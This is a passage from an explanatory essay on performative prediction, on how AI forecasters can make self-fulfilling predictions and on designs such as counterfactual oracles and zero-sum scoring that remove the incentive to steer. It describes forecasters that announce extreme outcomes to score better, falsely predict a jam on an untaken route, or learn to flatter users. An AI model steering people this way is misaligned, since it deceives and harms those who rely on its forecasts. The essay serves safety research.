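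In a shakier market, where the chance of a crash is 0.6 + 0.3*p*, the honest forecast is about 86%. The same forecaster announces 100%, which raises the chance to 90%. In both markets she makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the shareholders when a crash is unlikely but harms them when it is likely.

With several fixed points, she can also choose between very different futures. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

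*R*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Squared error gives these penalties:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that could announce only correct forecasts would get the same expected score from 10% and 90%, although the difference matters to depositors. It would never choose 60%, because a fixed point that lies between others never gets the best score under a strictly proper rule. A system that can announce any forecast and maximizes only its score announces 100%, and a run almost always follows. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, it would announce 0%, which is just as arbitrary.

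### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the gap is at most half the steepest slope of the response function. If each extra percentage point in the forecast adds at most a quarter of a point to the actual chance, the forecast can be wrong by at most 12.5 points. Simulations with straight-line responses reached this limit for slopes up to one-half, where the gap can be 25 points. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the limit is a little under half as large.

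An exaggerated prediction can be further from the fixed point than from the outcome, because the exaggeration moves the outcome too. If the slope *s* is below 1, the prediction is at most *s*/(2 − 2*s*) from the fixed point, which is 50 percentage points when *s* is one-half.

They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of these runs, the distance was above 0.138. The simulations show that large errors don't require strange responses, but they don't measure how wrong a real forecaster would be, because they assume simple responses that the forecaster knows perfectly.

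Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some strictly proper rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by making accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even when the error is tiny, the forecaster still prefers an extreme fixed point to a moderate one.

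A forecaster who only corrects her forecast after each result doesn't have this preference. In the newspaper example, if she starts at 50% and announces each actual chance as her next forecast, her forecast moves to 47.6% and eventually to 10%. If she starts at 70%, it moves to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such procedures safer because nothing in them pushes the world towards certainty. But what happens to the depositors then depends on her first forecast.

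### Calibrated and stuck in the middle

Correcting a forecast until it matches the results can also lead to a bad forecast from every starting point. Perdomo proves this with an event whose chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who uses each resulting chance as the next forecast moves to 50% one point at a time, whether they start at 0% or 100%. The small push works as it does in Armstrong's donor example, except that here it leads to the middle.

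As with the candidate whose supporters stay at home, no single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster can be right on average by choosing at random between a forecast just below the jump and one just above it. Her forecasts pass every calibration test that doesn't depend on a sudden jump at 50%, but their expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could get here. If she announced 0% or 100%, she would be off by one percentage point and her expected squared error would be 0.01.

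Suppose the event is a bank failing. The calibrated forecaster leaves the bank with a 50% chance of failing, while announcing 0% would reduce that chance to 1%. If the event is a successful street festival, the town would prefer a forecast of 100%. In both cases, the calibrated forecast is worse for the recipients than a different forecast that would have been nearly correct. But a forecaster who cared only about her expected error would be no safer, since she would be indifferent between announcing 0% and 100%.

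The calibrated forecaster is also unlikely to discover the problem from her own records. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no events, a suitable kind of calibration leads to performative stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a stable model shapes the data so that its own predictions look optimal in hindsight. Given the outcomes recorded when she announced about 50%, no other forecast would have done better. She would have to announce something quite different to learn that the event could be much more predictable.

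### When people can choose what to follow

In the methods described so far, what recipients like doesn't affect which prediction gets made. It does in the process Demski described, because the machine learns to make the predictions that work well as suggestions. The person and the machine together find a fixed point, although neither is searching for one.

However, repeated use favours predictions that people readily follow, and these overlap only partly with the predictions they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a woman asks each morning whether she will go for a run. If the machine predicts a run, she goes 80% of the time, and if it predicts that she will stay in, she stays in 95% of the time. By the formula for Kosoy's model, the machine ends up predicting that she will stay in on four days out of five. She may be glad of every run she takes and still train the machine to predict that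 she will stay in, because staying in is easier.

If the machine predicts where this process is leading and skips to that point, the person has fewer chances to notice an unwelcome pattern and resist it.

What the machine expects of itself can even determine which self-fulfilling prediction it makes. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* reports that a commenter called Bunthut won Maxwell's $100 prize for a clear account of what might go wrong with a machine that doesn't recognise itself in its picture of the world. In Bunthut's example, the machine believes that a metal box on its owner's desk always announces the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. It doesn't realise that it is the box. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would make the owner rely more on paper, and so on paperclips,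 so the machine expects the box to give the lowest answer that would come true. It therefore gives that answer, which comes true.

Nobody in this story wants paperclips. The machine would have been equally correct if it had believed that the box always announces the self-fulfilling prediction its owner would like best. The example is fanciful, but it suggests that a predictor's early beliefs about what predictors do could matter a great deal.

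People also have less reason to resist a prediction that suits them. The blog post *societal fixed points* (2011) observes that most people have heard of supply and demand, but they don't buy the most expensive things in the shop to prove economists wrong, because they think the arrangement works in their favour. The post also mentions a trivial fixed point, in which the model has no effect because nobody knows or believes it.

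Recipients can move towards that point by ignoring a forecaster, and sometimes only a few need to do so. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that one reader in thirty ignores the newspaper, and that the actual chance of a run is a weighted average, with a weight of 1/30 on that 10% and 29/30 on the original response. The fixed points at 60% and 90% then disappear, leaving only the one at 10%. The system with the best-score habit also changes its announcement, from 100% to about 3%.

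This works so well because the original curve stays very close to the diagonal, so a slight pull towards the baseline separates the two. Where people react more sharply, a few sceptics make little difference. If three of the bank's hundred depositors ignore a forecast that everyone will withdraw, the others still empty the bank and those three lose their money. Sceptics also help only if the baseline is good, because they pull the curve towards it. If the bank had a 90% chance of a run without any forecast, enough sceptics would remove the calm fixed point instead.

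Replacing a forecaster is a stronger remedy, because it can lead to a better outcome than the baseline. If a town's forecaster correctly predicts a dull festival every year, the organisers can't fault his accuracy. But if a similar town nearby has a forecaster who correctly predicts a full festival every year, they have a good reason to hire her instead. Competition between forecasters could then favour the predictions that recipients like.

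Without the other town for comparison, the organisers can't tell a forecaster whose predictions make festivals dull from one who has noticed that nobody likes the music. If they dismiss every forecaster who brings bad news, they will also lose the one who would have warned them in time to book a better band. In the $1,000 loan example, the lender is the customer who can switch to another credit-scoring company, and it breaks even whether the score implies 5% or 20%.

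## Looking good and being good

Competition between forecasters can favour predictions that recipients like, but recipients can judge a prediction only by what they know when they hear it. In one version of Armstrong's example, the predictor announces that a million-dollar company will make a profit of $10 million next year. The owner reviews his projects and finds that most are solid and dull, while one is an enormous gamble. He can imagine no other way to make $10 million, so he cancels everything else and puts all his money into the gamble. The project takes off, and the forecast comes true.

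The avoidance argument would lead us to expect this, since the owner liked the prediction and carried it out. But he might have been wrong to like it, for any of four reasons:

- Omissions: the forecast covers profit and nothing else, so he doesn't learn that he will have to dismiss thirty employees.
- Late costs: the forecast covers only next year, and the year after that he loses a lawsuit over the new product and has to pay $12 million.
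- Misjudged values: he gets the money and finds that he was happier running a small company.
- Unseen alternatives: if the predictor had announced $12 million, he might have looked harder and found a safer project that earned it.

A broader forecast would have included what was omitted, and a longer one would have included the late drawback. Neither would correct misjudged values, because the owner could know every fact about his future and still overestimate how much he will enjoy it. Even if the forecast is complete and he judges it perfectly, he can miss a better alternative that he wasn't shown. This happened to the woman whose forecaster announced the office job when she could have had a thriving bakery.

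Omissions and late costs are hidden drawbacks, so they violate premise 3. Misjudged values and unseen alternatives are compatible with all five premises.

A single figure can also leave out risk. Suppose the gamble has a one in ten chance of earning $109 million and otherwise loses the company's entire million. The average result is 0.1 × 109 − 0.9 × 1, or $10 million. A forecaster who reports averages can announce $10 million and be right, although no owner earns that amount and nine out of ten who take the gamble are ruined.

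### Forecasts that people want to hear

A predictor could come to make forecasts like this without anyone intending it. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), even an AI system that is only trying to be correct may in effect be able to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. Like Kosoy's predictor, a system that learns from its published record tends towards predictions that people reliably make come true, so it may learn to make forecasts that they find attractive. Armstrong fears that it could learn this gradually from ordinary forecasts and get better at influencing people.

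Much of this pressure is helpful, because outcomes that look bad usually are bad. But it also favours bad outcomes whose drawbacks recipients can't see.

The pressure is more direct if people rate the answers. *RLHS* (2025) notes that developers train customer-advice chatbots on how satisfied users are with the conversation, not on how well the users' decisions turn out. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making users too optimistic about a purchase. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the user decides, and only then asking for the rating. If the company owner rated his forecast after a simulation that included the lawsuit and his regrets, the rating would reflect late costs and misjudged values. But the simulation has to be accurate and run far enough ahead, and it wouldn't show him the safer project he never considered.

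Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing the reward for influence. Their predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers would never feed back into its training. The data would label most text as a particular person's claim, so that the predictor learns what people like to hear without learning to say it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, they specify what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for it, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

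Even a predictor with no interest in the outcome could mislead the owner. If the owner asks only about next year's profit, a correct answer of $10 million leaves out the lawsuit.

### Telling recipients more

The simplest way to help the owner is to give him a fuller forecast. If he had known about the dismissals, the lawsuit and the nine in ten chance of ruin, he would probably have kept his other projects, and the forecast of $10 million would not have come true. Maxwell's remark that a detailed forecast could let people avoid an unwanted outcome also applies here.

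Fuller forecasts can therefore deal with omissions and drawbacks that appear late, if someone thinks to include the right quantities and can predict them far enough ahead. They don't correct misjudged values. They also don't reveal unseen alternatives, because even a complete description of one future contains nothing about the others.

Extra detail also gives a forecaster more ways to influence people. In Armstrong's strangest example, the predictor announces a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, converts each number to the letter at that position in the alphabet, and gets SUPERINT. He takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns him exactly that sum.

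One response is to restrict what a forecaster can announce. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an AI system that can only pick from a short list of answers its users believe to be harmless. They warn that this works worst when naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely. The company owner's question is such a case. If the list were "less than last year", "about the same" and "far more", the answer "far more" could still send him looking for a gamble. A short answer is safer if the forecaster may be trying to influence him, but it leaves out more of what he needs to know.

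### What would have happened anyway

A counterfactual prediction describes what would happen if nobody heard or used the prediction. For the owner, it might be a profit of $100,000. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design gives a forecaster a reason to make such predictions honestly:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a computer can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The forecaster answers, and a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
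3. If the answer is hidden, the computer waits for the result and scores the forecaster's accuracy.
4. If people see the answer, the forecaster gets no score.

The forecaster's reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is an ordinary accuracy score and *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. It can't gain by announcing an attractive figure, because its answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it.

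Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies with baseline profits from 0 to 25. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network that learned only from hidden answers eventually predicted the baselines almost perfectly, but its published forecasts remained wrong. For a company with a baseline of 6, it would forecast 6, and the company would then make 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Readers therefore need to know that a counterfactual prediction isn't supposed to match what happens after they read it.

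Learning is also slow. If the device hides one answer in twenty, the forecaster needs about 20,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Doctors also have to try a medical treatment in the hidden cases to learn whether it works, even though nobody has seen the forecast.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual prediction describes the wrong world, because the person who asked has now read the answer. This is a good objection if the owner wants to know what will happen. But the prediction is still useful for comparison, since it shows him what he would give up by chasing the $10 million. It therefore reveals one unseen alternative, the baseline, but no others, and it can have the same omissions and late costs as any other forecast.

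Heitzig proposes reporting a range rather than a single probability. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would each prove correct if she were told it. These values are called fixed points. Heitzig's forecaster follows a fixed rule, so it can't choose the one it prefers. It reports the smallest set of values that stays correct even if readers narrow it down and act on the narrower version. For simple questions like hers, this is usually the range from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. If her baseline is 30% and correction leads down to 10%, the answer is "10% to 30%", which leaves out the 90% she would like best. A variant that includes every fixed point gives "10% to 90%". From this she learns that a much better outcome is possible, but not how to reach it.

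### When forecasters read each other

Counterfactual predictions can become self-fulfilling again if there is more than one forecaster. In an online post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual forecaster and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each forecaster predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other's.

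If the first forecaster plans to announce 6 for the company with a baseline of 6, the second expects people to react to that and predicts 7.8. The first then allows for people reading 7.8 and predicts 8.88. They agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was supposed to avoid. If there were several fixed points, the two forecasters could settle on a bad one.

A single forecaster can have the same problem if people ask it again. When the device hides an answer that the owner badly wants, he may rephrase the question and read the new answer. The hidden forecast is then scored against what happens after he has read a very similar one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second forecaster the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden.

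Maxwell suggests in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that the question could ask the forecaster to assume that people also ignore every other highly accurate predictor. Scoring the answers would require rival companies to hide their forecasts on the same subject at the same time. Asking about a world where such predictors can't exist would avoid this, but Hudson and Treutlein point out that nobody knows how to train a forecaster to answer such a question, because no real case could be used to score its answers. That world might also be too different from ours for the answers to be very useful.

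### Comparing actions

The owner mainly wants to know which projects to back. Conditional predictions would show him what to expect from each choice, including the safer project if somebody lists it, so they reveal unseen alternatives more directly than a range or a baseline does. If each prediction covers enough quantities and years, they can also deal with omissions and late costs.

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin recommend predictions of this kind for public services. They argue that an ordinary forecast makes an outcome look inevitable even though the outcome partly depends on what officials decide. Their example is an employment office with too few places on its training courses. Some officials want to reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think people at high risk won't benefit. Others want to offer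 places to the people at highest risk first.

A forecast of who will stay unemployed can't settle this disagreement. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that people at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most from it. They estimated that prioritizing these people would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without increasing long-term unemployment overall. With predictions of how each person would do with and without training, both groups of officials could have seen that they wanted the same policy. Such predictions let people apply their own values but don't correct values they have misjudged.

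With conditional predictions, as in the intensive care unit, a forecaster can lie about an action to make sure that nobody takes it. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, traffic on Route A is hard to predict, so the forecaster announces a terrible jam there. Everyone takes Route B, where traffic is easy to predict, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false.

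Suppose the owner must choose between a bold project with a 50% chance of success and a cautious one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the owner chooses the bold project, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead announces 20% for the bold project, the owner chooses the cautious one, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The forecast for the cautious project is exactly right and the forecaster's record looks better, but the owner has halved his chance of success.

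This example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster solves the problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast. There are three ways around their result, but each has a cost:

- The owner can choose at random now and then, and give more weight to forecasts about the options he rarely picks. If he picks the cautious project once in a hundred times, its score counts a hundredfold. But he also has to be willing to pick a disastrous option occasionally.
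- He can pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for him. He then has to put a value on each result, so if he has misjudged what he values, the forecaster's incentives will be wrong too. He can add a bonus for accuracy if he knows that the best option beats the others by some minimum margin, as long as the bonus is too small to make misleading him worthwhile.
- He can ignore the part of the error that comes from uncertainty and score only how far the forecast misses the actual chance. Honest forecasts of the bold and cautious projects then score equally well. But he has to estimate the actual chance from repeated cases. A hospital with many similar patients could do this, whereas an owner who makes the choice once can't.

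### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson solves the problem by having two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one can gain only what the others lose. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's error minus its own. An option that is hard to predict adds the same amount to both errors, so neither gains by steering the owner away from it.

Call the forecasters A and B. If they disagree about a project, the owner believes the more optimistic one. Both give the correct figure of 25% for the cautious project, so only their forecasts for the bold project matter:

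| Forecasts for the bold project | Project he chooses | A's expected error | B's expected error | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce 50% | Bold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both announce 20% | Cautious | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A announces 50%, B announces 20% | Bold | 0.25 | 0.34 | +0.09 |

If both forecasters lie, either one can gain by telling the truth, so lying isn't stable. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If A announced 60% for the cautious project, the owner would choose it, and A would lose to B, whose 25% forecast was correct.

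In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but small errors there may not lower their scores. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others, so forecasters are unlikely to have such incentives by accident.

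The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the cautious project has a 40% chance of success. A knows this, but B thinks the chance is 5%. If A announces 51%, the owner chooses the cautious project. A's forecast is 11 percentage points too high, but B's is 35 points too low, so A scores +0.11 instead of the 0 it would get if the owner chose the bold project. The contest no longer protects the owner, because A gains by steering him towards the project whose chances B misjudges. The theorem would also fail if the forecasters colluded.

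Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasters with rewards for influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, they became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving earlier in training. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

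In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the decision. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from that model removed this behavior faster and more completely than simply taking away the reward for steering. This is encouraging because the two predictions did not have to agree exactly. But both came from one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about competing models with very different knowledge. The decision maker was also much simpler than a person.

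Forecasters can still influence any choice that the list of actions leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a prediction about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, so that they order something cheap there. The diner can prevent this by listing every dish at every restaurant. Hudson proves that the diner can then choose by repeatedly dividing the options in half and keeping the better half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand dishes.

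Joint scoring gives the company owner a more trustworthy comparison of the listed projects, but it can't add a project nobody has thought of. He also has to ask about the right quantities over a long enough period. To guard against misjudged values, he could ask how satisfied he would be with each choice in ten years. But if wealth changes what he cares about, he may one day be satisfied with a life he would reject now, and an honest forecast of his satisfaction wouldn't help him decide which judgement to trust.
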